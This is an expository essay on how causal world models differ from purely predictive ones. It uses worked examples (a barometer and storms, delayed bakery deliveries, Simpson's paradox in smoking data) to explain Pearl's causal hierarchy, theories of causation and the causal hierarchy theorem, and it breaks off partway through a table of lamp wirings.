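# Predicting and Producing: How Causal World Models Differ from Predictive Models

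## Two models with the same predictions and different effects

A predictive model gives the probability of one thing when somebody has observed another. A causal model also gives the probability of an outcome when somebody changes part of the system. The most complete causal models cover what would have happened in a particular case if one part of it had been different. The distinction matters in artificial intelligence because engineers want to choose actions with world models, which are learned models of how an environment's states follow one another, but train them mostly to predict. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that the learning machines of the day worked almost entirely in the predictive mode, and that this put severe theoretical limits on what they could do. Theorems and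 experiments can each help settle whether those limits apply to current systems, but arithmetic is enough to show the distinction itself.

In a hypothetical town, the air pressure is low on half of all days and high on the other half, but nobody records it. The town clerk records whether the barometer fell and whether a storm came. Low pressure usually comes with a falling barometer and a storm, and high pressure with neither. The barometer follows this pattern on 90% of days, and storms follow it on 80%. Given the pressure, whether the barometer falls is independent of whether a storm comes. U = 1 denotes low pressure, B = 1 a falling barometer and S = 1 a storm.

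On a low-pressure day, the probability that the barometer falls and a storm comes is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. On a high-pressure day, it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Half the days are of each kind, so the probability of both events across all days is (0.72 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.37. The probability of a falling barometer with no storm is (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.13. By symmetry, the probability of neither event is also 0.37, and the probability of a storm without a falling barometer is also 0.13.

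| | Storm (S = 1) | No storm (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls (B = 1) | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Barometer does not fall (B = 0) | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The barometer falls on half of all days, and 0.37 / 0.5 = 74% of those days bring a storm.

In a rival theory, air pressure plays no part and the barometer itself causes the weather. The barometer falls on half of all days for no known reason, and a storm follows with probability 0.74 when it falls and 0.26 when it does not. This is absurd as meteorology, but it describes the clerk's records perfectly, because 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37 and 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13. Since all four cells of the table come out the same, even a thousand years of daily records would not favour either theory over the other.

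The two models give different chances of a storm when somebody opens the barometer's case and pushes the needle down. In the pressure model, hidden pressure drives the weather, so the push doesn't affect the weather and the chance of a storm is 0.5, as on any other day. In the needle model, the barometer drives the weather, and the chance is 0.74.

### Seeing and setting

The 74% is an association, the probability of a storm on days when the barometer fell, written P(S=1 | B=1). Pushing the needle is an intervention, which sets the barometer from outside regardless of what would normally determine it. The resulting probability of a storm is written P(S=1 | do(B=1)). The two probabilities differ in the pressure model because a barometer that falls on its own is evidence of low pressure. Seeing it fall raises the probability of low pressure from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of a storm is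 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Pushing the needle gives no evidence about the pressure, so the probability of low pressure stays at 0.5 and the probability of a storm is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which forcing the gauge on an espresso machine to zero does not change the pressure in the boiler, even though the gauge is normally a good guide to it.

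A causal graph shows the difference between the two models. It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. The pressure model is B ← U → S, and the needle model is B → S. In the pressure model, U is a hidden common cause (or unobserved confounder), an unrecorded variable that affects two recorded ones and so makes them correlated. A hidden common cause probably also explains a case that Melanie Mitchell retells in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A team trained a neural network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs, and found that it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the picture included a ruler. In the team's dataset, photographs with rulers were more often of malignant lesions, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. A ruler in the picture therefore helps predict malignancy without causing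 it.

Given a graph, there is a mechanical recipe for getting from seeing to setting. The graph lets one write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes (its "parents", pa):

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

To get the probabilities after an intervention on one variable Xⱼ, delete the factor for that variable and keep the rest:

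P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = x)) = ∏ᵢ≠ⱼ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

This holds for outcomes in which Xⱼ has the value x; all other outcomes get probability zero. The rule is called truncated factorisation. In the pressure model, the full product is P(U) P(B | U) P(S | U). Setting the barometer removes P(B | U), and summing P(U) P(S | U) over the two pressures gives a storm probability of 0.5. In the needle model, the product is P(B) P(S | B). Removing P(B) leaves P(S | B=1), which is 0.74.

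The recipe assumes that setting one variable leaves the workings of all the others unchanged, which the clerk's table cannot establish. It also needs the right graph. The rules of probability allow one to factorise a joint distribution in any order, so P(B) P(S | B) is a correct way to write the table even in a world where all the causal influence comes from pressure. But in that world, deleting P(B) to predict the effect of setting B gives the wrong answer. Kaddour and colleagues show this with an example of Pearl's about a farm. The season affects both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs, and rain and sprinkler both make the pavement slippery. Flipping the arrows, so that slipperiness "causes" the rain, gives a graph that works just as well for statistical purposes but is no use to a farmer deciding whether to turn the sprinkler off.

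A structural causal model adds an equation to the graph for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and a noise term. In the needle model, one equation would set S equal to B unless the noise term flips it, which happens on 26% of days. The equations add nothing for interventions, since the probabilities on the graph already gave the 0.74, but they help answer questions about one particular day.

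### Three levels of question

Suppose that last Tuesday the barometer fell and a storm came. Would the storm have come if the barometer had stayed up? This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. In the pressure model, the storm would have come anyway, because the needle did not cause it. In the needle model with the flipping equation above, the storm matched the barometer, so the noise term did not flip the outcome that day, and the weather would have been calm if the barometer had stayed up. This answer depends on the equation as well as the probabilities 0.74 and 0.26, because a different equation that yields the same probabilities can give a different answer.

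Pearl arranges the three kinds of question in levels, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining. His symbols for them are P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(yₓ | x′, y′). In the last of these x′ and y′ are what actually happened, and yₓ is the outcome there would have been had X been x. The barometer gives a question at each level, and the two models drift further apart as the levels go up:

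| Level | Question | Pressure model | Needle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The barometer fell. How likely is a storm? | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Intervention | Somebody forced the barometer down. How likely is a storm? | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual | It fell and a storm came. How likely was the storm had it stayed up? | 1 | 0 |

In Pearl's example, sales records are enough to show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Sales records alone can't establish what would happen if the shop doubled the price, even if the price has doubled before, because market conditions may have been different then and customers may have had other reasons for what they did. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a question at a higher level still. A controlled trial shows how aspirin affects headaches on average, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the patients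 who took it if they had not. A question at one level therefore needs information from that level or a higher one, a rule that later work proved as a theorem.

The scheme is still in everyday use. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised and unsupervised learning under association. It places multi-armed bandits, learning problems in which a program tries out options and observes the reward from each, under intervention. But the terms are now used more loosely. In Pearl's sense, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out, questions about interventions typically look forward and counterfactual ones look back at events that have already occurred. Papers on planning often use "counterfactual" for both. *Do-JEPA* (2026), which is about models that predict the results of actions, applies the word to the question of what would follow from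 taking one action instead of another. A planner compares actions before taking either, so in Pearl's terms that is a question about interventions.

### What a sequence predictor learns from the table

A sequence predictor is a model that gives the probability of the next item from the items before it. For a language model the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for a video model they can be frames. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole sequence:

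P(x₁, …, x_K) = ∏ₖ P(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P over the training data. *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) splits this loss into the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. The divergence is zero only when the two agree, so the best possible sequence predictor reproduces the conditional probabilities in its data exactly.

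Suppose such a predictor is trained on the clerk's records, with each day's barometer reading given before the storm outcome. The entropy of the table is 1.83 bits per day, which is the lowest score possible, and both the pressure model and the needle model achieve it. The pressure model gives a storm probability of 0.5 after someone pushes the needle, and the needle model gives 0.74, but this difference doesn't affect their scores because nobody pushed the needle on any recorded day. The predictor will learn P(B) = 0.5 and P(S | B) = 0.74 or 0.26, depending on the reading, which are the same probabilities the needle model uses. Nothing in the training establishes that these probabilities describe causal mechanisms, but anyone who enters a forced reading as if it were an ordinary one will get 0.74 back.

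Pearl holds that cleverer training goals do not help, since "the nature of our objective function does not matter" so long as the system optimises some property of the observed data and makes no reference to the world outside them. This is right about the loss, but observed data can include records of people doing things. Suppose the clerk's son pushes the needle down on days he picks by tossing a coin, and the clerk notes it in a third column. A sequence predictor trained on all three columns learns 0.74 for the days when the barometer fell by itself and 0.5 for the days when the boy pushed it. Both numbers are associations, and the 0.5 is also the correct effect of the push. (If the boy pushed the needle only when the sky looked dark, the learned number would again differ from the effect of the push.) Written text contains many such records, including drug trials, repair manuals, recipes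 and accounts of what went wrong. Pearl said in an interview with Amstat News (2023), "You can learn a lot of causal information from books", though he added that people, by contrast, have an innate causal model, or template, which they keep updating.

The order of the columns carries no causal information either. If the storm comes first and the barometer second, the loss is still 1.83 bits, and the predictor learns P(B=1 | S=1), which also happens to be 0.74 in this table. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) examines this symmetry in language models and suggests that capturing the direction of causation and time may require training objectives without it.

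Transformers, the network design behind most language models, use "causal attention", a misleading name because it refers to the order of the words, not to cause and effect. Attention is the step in which each position in a sequence takes in a weighted mixture of information from other positions. Causal attention masks later positions by adding minus infinity to their scores before the scores become weights. Those weights are then zero, so position t draws only on positions 1 to t. A footnote in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) explains that "causal" here refers to the built-in assumption that future inputs should not affect past ones. Similarly, "causal language modelling" just means predicting each token from the ones before it. In the sentence "the storm came after the barometer fell", the position for "barometer" can draw on "storm", but the position for "storm" cannot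 draw on "barometer", even though the barometer fell first.

### What people mean by a world model

"World model" is worse, because people use it in several different, legitimate ways. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds generators of 3D environments, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". The essay notes that the term covers both a video model that produces gorgeous but physically impossible flames and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) object that the same term is used for a representation, a predictor and a causal model, which involve different commitments.

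In its weakest sense, a world model is a representation of the current state of things. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) develops this sense in detail. Roughly, a network has a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity, but no function of the same simple kind can recover that state directly from the input. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network tracks its position on a floor plan. The definition explicitly does not require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions.

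The term "world model" implies more in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. There it refers to a transition model, which gives the next state from the current state and the action taken. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write it in their *World Models* survey as p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), where s is the state, o what the agent observes, r the reward and a the action. An agent can run such a model forward many steps to try out plans. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose 2018 work popularized the term, trained agents inside a learned environment of this sort and then moved them to the real task.

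The most demanding kind of world model is a causal world model, which also correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the environment's variables.

In the recorded talk *Language Models as World Models*, Jacob Andreas (2024) makes a comparison from astronomy that fits these senses fairly well. A map of the solar system shows how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, but not where either will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model turned by a crank, does show that, and can be used to find the next eclipse. But its maker has built the orbits into the gears, so it would have to be rebuilt to show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. Answering that question requires a simulation of the forces between the bodies. The orrery is the instructive case because its predictions can be excellent as long as nobody interferes with the planets.

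The barometer example also separates the senses of "world model". If a network forecasts storms from months of hourly barometer readings, and researchers find activity inside it that tracks the air pressure itself, which nobody gave it, the network might well have a world model by the standard of Li and colleagues. Yet if somebody forces the needle down in a way that looks like an ordinary fall, the network's internal estimate of the pressure will drop and it will forecast a higher chance of a storm.

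A model of transitions includes the action, which makes it safer in some cases but not all. Kori and Russo state that the probability of the next state given the state and the action equals the probability given do(action) if the actions in the training data were random or, more generally, if nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome once the state is taken into account (and if every action of interest has some chance of occurring). Otherwise, the conditional probability is, in their words, "only a predictive conditional". According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), the condition holds in fully instrumented simulators and in many tabletop robot set-ups, where the log contains all the information available to the robot's controller, but it can fail in open-world settings.

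Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients, who seldom recover, and cheap ones to healthy patients, who usually do. The treatments are equally good. A transition model trained on the hospital's log, with no record of how ill anyone was, will predict worse outcomes after expensive treatment, and it will be right as long as the doctor's habits don't change. But someone who uses the model to choose treatments will wrongly conclude that the expensive ones do harm. *Do-JEPA* adds that prediction error on the log does not reveal this mistake.

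A transition model that correctly predicts the result of every action in its repertoire may still not be a causal world model. For example, suppose a robot arm pushes a red block around a table at random for a week. The log is enough to learn what each push does, but not where the block will go after somebody glues it to the table or swaps it for a heavier one of the same colour, because those are interventions on variables that the arm never changed.

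## What it means to say that A produces B

An arrow in a causal graph means that one variable directly affects another. Philosophers have tried to explain what "affects" means in terms of regular succession, probability, forecasting and control. If any of the first three explanations is right, causation is a pattern in what happens, and a model that predicts such patterns well enough might need nothing more to represent causation.

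### Regularity and raised probability

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He argued that when one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first arrive and the second move off, but we never see a power pass between them. After enough repetitions, seeing the first event makes us expect the second, and Hume traced our idea of a necessary connection to that expectation.

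Some perfect regularities aren't causal, though. In an old textbook example, a factory hooter sounds in Manchester at five every afternoon, and moments later workers in London go home. The hooter fits Hume's definition of a cause, because the workers always leave after it sounds. But Hume added, as if he were only restating the definition, that without the first object the second would never have existed, and the workers would have gone home even if the hooter had broken. Requiring a perfect regularity is also too strict, because smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

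Probabilistic theories of causation are better suited to causes that only sometimes produce their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), the central idea of these theories is that causes change the probabilities of their effects. In the simplest version, C causes E if P(E | C) > P(E | not C). Smoking meets this condition, but so do the hooter and the falling barometer. Northcott (2009), in *Natural-born determinists*, identifies two threats to the definition: non-causes can raise the probability of an effect, and causes can lower it.

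Hans Reichenbach offered an answer to the trouble with non-causes in *The Direction of Time* (1956). His common cause principle holds that if A and B occur together more often than chance would allow, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause C. Once we know whether C occurred, A carries no further information about B:

P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C), and likewise given not C

Reichenbach's term for this is that C "screens off" A from B. A little algebra then gives the size of the correlation:

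P(A, B) − P(A) P(B) = P(C) P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

For the barometer and the storm, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12. That accounts for the whole difference between 0.37, how often the two actually occur together, and 0.25, how often they would by chance. So by a better definition, C causes E if C raises the probability of E and no earlier event screens C off from E.

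The word "earlier" matters here. If a spark lights a fuse and the fuse sets off a charge, the burning of the fuse screens off the spark from the explosion and satisfies the same equations as a common cause would. Only the order of events shows that the fuse came in between. The principle also has apparent exceptions. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for centuries, so the two are correlated, although they need not have a common cause. Measurements on entangled particles also show correlations that no common cause of Reichenbach's kind can explain, unless distant events can influence each other or some other equally natural assumption fails.

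### Better forecasts

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a criterion for causation that relies on time order. By this criterion, A causes B if the past of A improves a forecast of B that already uses all other available information. In the usual test, an analyst forecasts B from its own past, repeats the forecast with the past of A added, and compares the errors. The test is attractive because it needs only data and a forecasting method, and it gives a direction as well as a yes-or-no answer.

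A hidden common cause with two different delays is enough to fool the test. Suppose a bakery makes a random quantity of bread each day and sends half to each of two shops, in separate lorries. The drive to shop A takes one day and the drive to shop B takes two. Uₜ is how far the batch of day t is above or below average, in units that make its variance 1, and batches on different days are independent. The clerk at shop A miscounts a little, which adds an error eₜ with variance 0.25:

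Aₜ = Uₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Bₜ = Uₜ₋₂

Shop B's past deliveries don't help to forecast its next one, so a forecast from them has an error variance of 1. But yesterday's entry at shop A is for the same batch that reaches shop B today, so the best linear forecast is 0.8 × Aₜ₋₁, with an error variance of only 0.2. Shop B's records don't help to forecast shop A's deliveries. The test therefore indicates a one-way influence of A on B, even though shop B would still get its bread if the manager of shop A sent the lorry away.

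Granger's own definition avoids this problem because it refers to all the information in the universe, including the bakery's records. Once those are included, shop A's log adds nothing to the forecast. The usual test, however, uses only recorded series. This test can also miss real causes. If a thermostat held a room at exactly 20 degrees, the heating would have a large effect on the temperature, but the heating's past record would not improve on a constant forecast of 20.

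### Strategies that work

The bread records may be enough for a forecaster, but they aren't enough for somebody who wants to change shop B's deliveries. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979) based an argument on this difference. She had received a letter from TIAA-CREF, a company that insures college teachers. The company admitted that it would not be true to tell her "if you own a TIAA life insurance policy you'll live longer", but added that its customers do live longer, on average, than those of commercial insurers. Owning a policy is therefore associated with a longer life, even though buying one is not an effective strategy for living longer. This means that laws of association can't distinguish strategies that work from those that don't. Since that difference is objective, Cartwright concluded, there must be causal laws as well.

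One could reply that the insurer should have compared people in similar circumstances, and that the advantage would then disappear. Northcott's other threat is relevant to this reply. Cartwright's example is smoking, which causes heart disease, but smokers may also be more likely to exercise, which prevents it. In the invented figures below, half of all people smoke, and a fashion leads 90% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers to exercise.

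| Risk of heart disease | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who don't | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 13% | 27.5% |

Smoking raises the risk in each group, but smokers as a whole have less than half the risk of non-smokers. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. To find the effect of smoking, one has to compare the risks of smokers and non-smokers within each group, then average them across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the whole population, which is half. The risk would be 25% if everybody smoked and 17.5% if nobody did, so giving up smoking is an effective strategy for lowering the risk.

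The definition of an effective strategy depends on which circumstances count as "like". Cartwright discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men, although the difference largely vanished within departments because women tended to apply to more competitive ones. Dividing the applicants by department seems fair because applying to a competitive department can cause rejection. If dividing them by roller-skating ability had made the difference vanish, nobody would have accepted that as a defence of the university, because skating well doesn't cause rejection. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary of Cartwright, causes raise the probability of their effects only in situations of "causal homogeneity", where the other causes of the effect are held equal. The list of what to hold equal is therefore a list of causes, so the definition has to refer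 to causes.

I think this is right about the list, but Cartwright also required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every homogeneous situation.

 

If a cause had to raise the probability of its effect in every group, a drug that helps most patients but harms the few with a rare gene would not count as a cause of recovery. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, attributes the emphasis on raising probabilities to the lack of an adequate theory of confounding. An arrow in a causal graph doesn't specify whether the cause raises or lowers the probability of its effect. The analyst works that out afterwards from the probabilities and the causal assumptions together.

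### Changing the cause to see what happens

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) explains causation in terms of control. Roughly, X causes Y if there is a possible intervention on X that would change Y, or the probability of Y, in at least some circumstances. In *Causation with a Human Face*, an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, Woodward calls this a weak or minimal notion, which requires only "some way of wiggling the candidate cause" so that the effect changes. The account explains why people distinguish causes from mere correlates, since causes can be used to change other things. Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, so the moon counts as a cause of the tides because they would change if something moved it.

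An intervention on X must cause the change in X, override whatever normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be independent of the other causes of Y. A coin toss that decides which patients get a drug can meet all these conditions. A doctor who gives the drug to the sickest patients violates the last one. If patients feel better merely because somebody is treating them, the assignment violates the third, because it affects their recovery other than through the drug.

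These conditions use causal terms, which invites the charge of circularity. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything else, but denies that the circle is vicious. To decide whether the drug causes recovery, one needs causal knowledge about the coin and about other influences on recovery, but one doesn't need to know already whether the drug works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes older accounts that tried to start from free human action, argue that it is not itself a causal notion, and build a non-circular definition on it. Critics found this reduction unconvincing.

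Woodward's reply works for the coin because we have independent grounds for counting it as an intervention, but the problem also takes a harder form. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, ask which real actions count as interventions in a model. Presumably an action on a treatment must change the treatment in the right way and leave alone how the outcome depends on it. They prove that the seemingly natural way of making this precise is circular, because no action could then refute a model that fits the observational data. Suppose somebody pushes a barometer's needle down a hundred times and gets no extra storms. A defender of the model in which the needle causes storms can say that the pushes must have disturbed the link between needle and weather, and so were not interventions on the needle. To test a causal model, one therefore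 has to decide what counts as an intervention without relying on whether the model's prediction came true.

### Two rocks and a bomber

People who agree about what every intervention would do can still disagree about what caused a particular event. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. An event e depends on c if e would not have occurred without c, whereas c produces e if c helps to bring e about. Production is harder to define, but it typically involves a connected process running from c to e.

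A can produce B even when B doesn't depend on A. Suppose two friends, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a window. As Stephen Yablo tells it in *De Facto Dependence*, Suzy's rock hits the window and Billy's flies through the empty frame. Suzy's throw produced the breakage, but the breakage didn't depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the window anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

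Dependence can also occur without production, as in a wartime story of Hall's that De Vreese and Weber retell. Suzy flies a bomber, and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who is about to attack her, and Suzy, who notices none of this, bombs her target. The bombing depended on Billy's shot, because the enemy would otherwise have stopped her. But nothing travelled from Billy's guns to the target, and Hall denies that the shot helped to produce the explosion. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, calls this pattern double prevention, because one event prevents another from preventing a third. He thinks the well-known arguments against counting it as causation apply to only some cases.

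The do-notation captures dependence. Nothing in its definition, which Pearl gives in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, refers to a process connecting the cause to its effect. (Hall's dependence concerns particular events, so strictly its counterpart is the counterfactual level, but the idea is the same.) If S and B are 1 when Suzy and Billy throw, and W is 1 when the window breaks, the simplest equation is

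W = S or B

Setting S to 0 while Billy still throws leaves W at 1. The equation treats the two children exactly alike, so it can't show whose rock did it. For the bombing, let E be the enemy's attack, F Billy's shot and T the destruction of the target:

T = not (E and not F)

With the enemy on his way, setting F to 0 changes T from 1 to 0, so Billy's shot counts as a cause.

A more detailed model can recover the right answer about the window. In this model, Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit and set Suzy's throw to 0, the window doesn't break, so its breaking depends on her throw. Yablo similarly proposes that an effect may depend on its cause once we hold suitable other facts fixed. Choosing those facts takes skill, and the modeller has to specify whose rock hits first. Plain dependence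 is usually enough for a planner, which needs to find the actions that would change the outcome, but it isn't enough for deciding which child should pay for the window.

### Can prediction do all the work?

Granger's test went wrong because it lacked the bakery's records, and the smoking figures misled until exercise was taken into account. This suggests a deflationary view, on which believing that A causes B is just a matter of what one would predict about B, given A and a rich enough description of the circumstances. Two formulas make the view look attractive:

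P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u)

If u describes the right circumstances, both sums use the same conditional probabilities and differ only in the weights, as in the barometer example.

In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber takes u to be the values of all the exogenous variables, the ones a model leaves unexplained. He argues that anyone who learns of an intervention learns that X has the value x, that someone gave it that value, and that the context is otherwise the same. Conditioning on this total evidence gives the effect of the intervention. Huber says this requires no causal assumptions beyond sorting the variables into exogenous and endogenous.

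This reduction runs into a problem because, in the models Huber considers, the exogenous variables determine everything else, including X. If pressure and noise together make the needle fall on some day, no day can have the same pressure and noise but the needle up. Such a combination has probability zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability leaves the probability of a storm given that combination undefined. Huber acknowledges that such gaps arise, assumes that some precaution will deal with them, and notes that one can always consult the causal model. But the reduction was supposed to do without the causal model. One could use a shorter list of circumstances, such as the direct causes of X, but Huber points out that finding those takes further causal assumptions.

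Another approach adds variables to the description, such as one that records whether somebody set the needle. Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni, Benjamin Levinstein and Bruce Rushing defend a reduction of this kind in "A Bayesian reduction of causation" (2026). Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes their paper as reducing interventional reasoning to probabilistic reasoning over enriched variable spaces. In the abstract of a talk, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni (2025) presents the reduction as a challenge to Pearl's view that causal claims don't reduce to probabilistic ones, and to the claim that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved this for structural causal models. Mohseni also promises a representation theorem in the style of Bruno de Finetti.

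De Finetti's original theorem is about repeated events such as coin tosses. If somebody thinks that the order of the tosses makes no difference, however long the sequence, their probability for any particular run of n tosses with k heads must have the form

∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

They would have the same beliefs if they thought the coin had a fixed but unknown bias θ, and μ described their opinion about it. We don't have to assume that the bias exists in the world, because it can be derived from their expectations about tosses. A causal version would do the same for mechanisms. Someone with suitably symmetrical expectations about observed and manipulated cases would reason as if they believed that some causal model was true but were unsure which one.

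If that works, causal beliefs need nothing that probability cannot express. A predictor whose variables included who set what could hold them simply by having the right conditional probabilities. Ortega (2014), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, also starts from probabilities as degrees of belief, but concludes that Bayesian theory must be enriched with causal interventions before it can model agency. The two positions may be closer than they sound. The new variable is useful only if the predictor expects the setting of the needle to be independent of the weather, and much of the disagreement is about whether that expectation is an ordinary probability judgement or already a causal belief.

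The reduction would not remove the need for evidence about interventions. A Bayesian who gives the pressure and needle models equal chances puts the probability of a storm after a push at 0.62, halfway between their answers, however many ordinary records there are. If fifty of a hundred pushes were followed by storms, the evidence would favour the pressure model by almost half a million to one. The same problem arises with trained networks. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of digits in which ink hue tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape 26% of the time.

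A reduction of interventions also wouldn't settle what would have happened in a particular case. Nayebi gives an example with a fair coin and two actions, 0 and 1. In one model, the coin alone determines the outcome. In the other, action 1 reverses the coin's result. Each action leads to each outcome half the time in both models, so they give the same probabilities for every intervention. But if somebody took action 0 and got outcome 1, action 1 would have given outcome 1 in the first model and outcome 0 in the second.

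## What observation alone can and cannot settle

The two coin models predict the same results for every experiment but differ about what would have happened in a particular case. Similarly, the barometer models predict the same observations but different experimental results. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that every table of observations on two or more variables has rival explanations of this sort, so the problem does not arise only because the clerk's table is small and symmetrical.

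### The causal hierarchy theorem

Let M\* be the structural causal model that actually generates the data, and let M be any other model of the same recorded variables. M\* ∼₁ M means that the two give the same associations, M\* ∼₂ M that they give the same probabilities under every intervention, and M\* ∼₃ M that they give the same answers to every counterfactual question. Level 2 collapses to level 1 if

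M\* ∼₁ M implies M\* ∼₂ M, for every M

If level 2 collapsed to level 1, a researcher could fit any model to the observations and read the effects of interventions off it, because all the models that fitted would agree on those effects. Level 3 collapses to level 2 if every model that agrees with M\* at level 2 (∼₂) also agrees with it at level 3 (∼₃). For almost every M\*, neither collapse happens, according to the causal hierarchy theorem.

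If there are finitely many variables with finitely many values, a finite list of probabilities covers everything a model implies at all three levels, so we can treat each model as a point in a space with many dimensions. "Almost" means that the models for which a collapse happens have no volume in that space, just as a line has no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has probability zero of being one of them. Such models do exist. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y always copies X, experiments settle every counterfactual question about the two. All the exceptions are cases in which experiments settle counterfactuals, because observations never settle all the effects of interventions, whatever M\* is.

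To prove this, Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival model in which a single hidden variable determines all the recorded ones. If the needle model is true, the rival's hidden variable could be a daily lottery with four outcomes, one for each cell of the clerk's table, with probabilities 0.37, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.37. The outcome fixes both the barometer and the weather, and neither affects the other. This reproduces the table exactly, but pushing the needle no longer changes the weather. The same construction works for any number of variables and any pattern of correlations.

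If no recorded variable affects another in the true model, the rival must instead include an effect that leaves no trace in the observations. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. These results would fit a useless treatment, but they would also fit a model in which each patient has two hidden coin flips. In that model, patients take the treatment if their coins match, and they recover if the first coin shows heads. The treatment would also cure anyone with tails and then heads, but those patients never take it because their coins don't match. If everybody had to take the treatment, three quarters would recover. A lack of correlation therefore doesn't establish a lack of causation either.

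More data and computing power cannot settle which model is right, because the rivals agree on every possible observation. A network trained on observations can still get interventions right. One that happened to be biased towards explanations like the pressure model would predict the push correctly, but that bias would have to come from somewhere other than the clerk's records. Cartwright sums up the general point as "no causes in, no causes out".

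*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) defines negligible sets by topology rather than volume, which connects them directly to statistical testing. The paper confirms that observations never settle all the effects of interventions. Its main theorem is that the cases in which experiments settle every counterfactual form a "meager" set, which is roughly a countable collection of pieces that are all full of holes. Statistical tests can't verify any hypothesis contained in such a set, even in the weak sense of accepting it in the long run if it is true while keeping false acceptances below some fixed rate. So even unlimited perfect experiments couldn't confirm an assumption strong enough to settle counterfactuals in general.

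### How much information is missing

The theorem establishes that information is missing, but not how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing information in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the answers about interventions given the answers about associations.

Three lamps, A, B and C, can illustrate one of Emadi's constructions. They are always either all off (0) or all on (1), half the time each. One lamp, the root, comes on at random. Each of the others copies either the root or a lamp that copies the root. Observation alone can't distinguish the nine possible wirings. But forcing a lamp to 0 also turns off every lamp that copies it, directly or through another lamp, while the rest are still on half the time. The table lists the lamps that are certain to be off after each intervention.

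| Wiring | A forced to 0 | B forced to 0 | C forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ← A → C | A, B, C | B | C |
| A ← B → C | A | A, B, C | C |
| A ← C → B | A | B | A, B, C |
| A → B → C | A, B, C | B, C | C |
| A → C → B | A, B, C | B | B, C |
| B → A → C | A, C | A, B, C | C |
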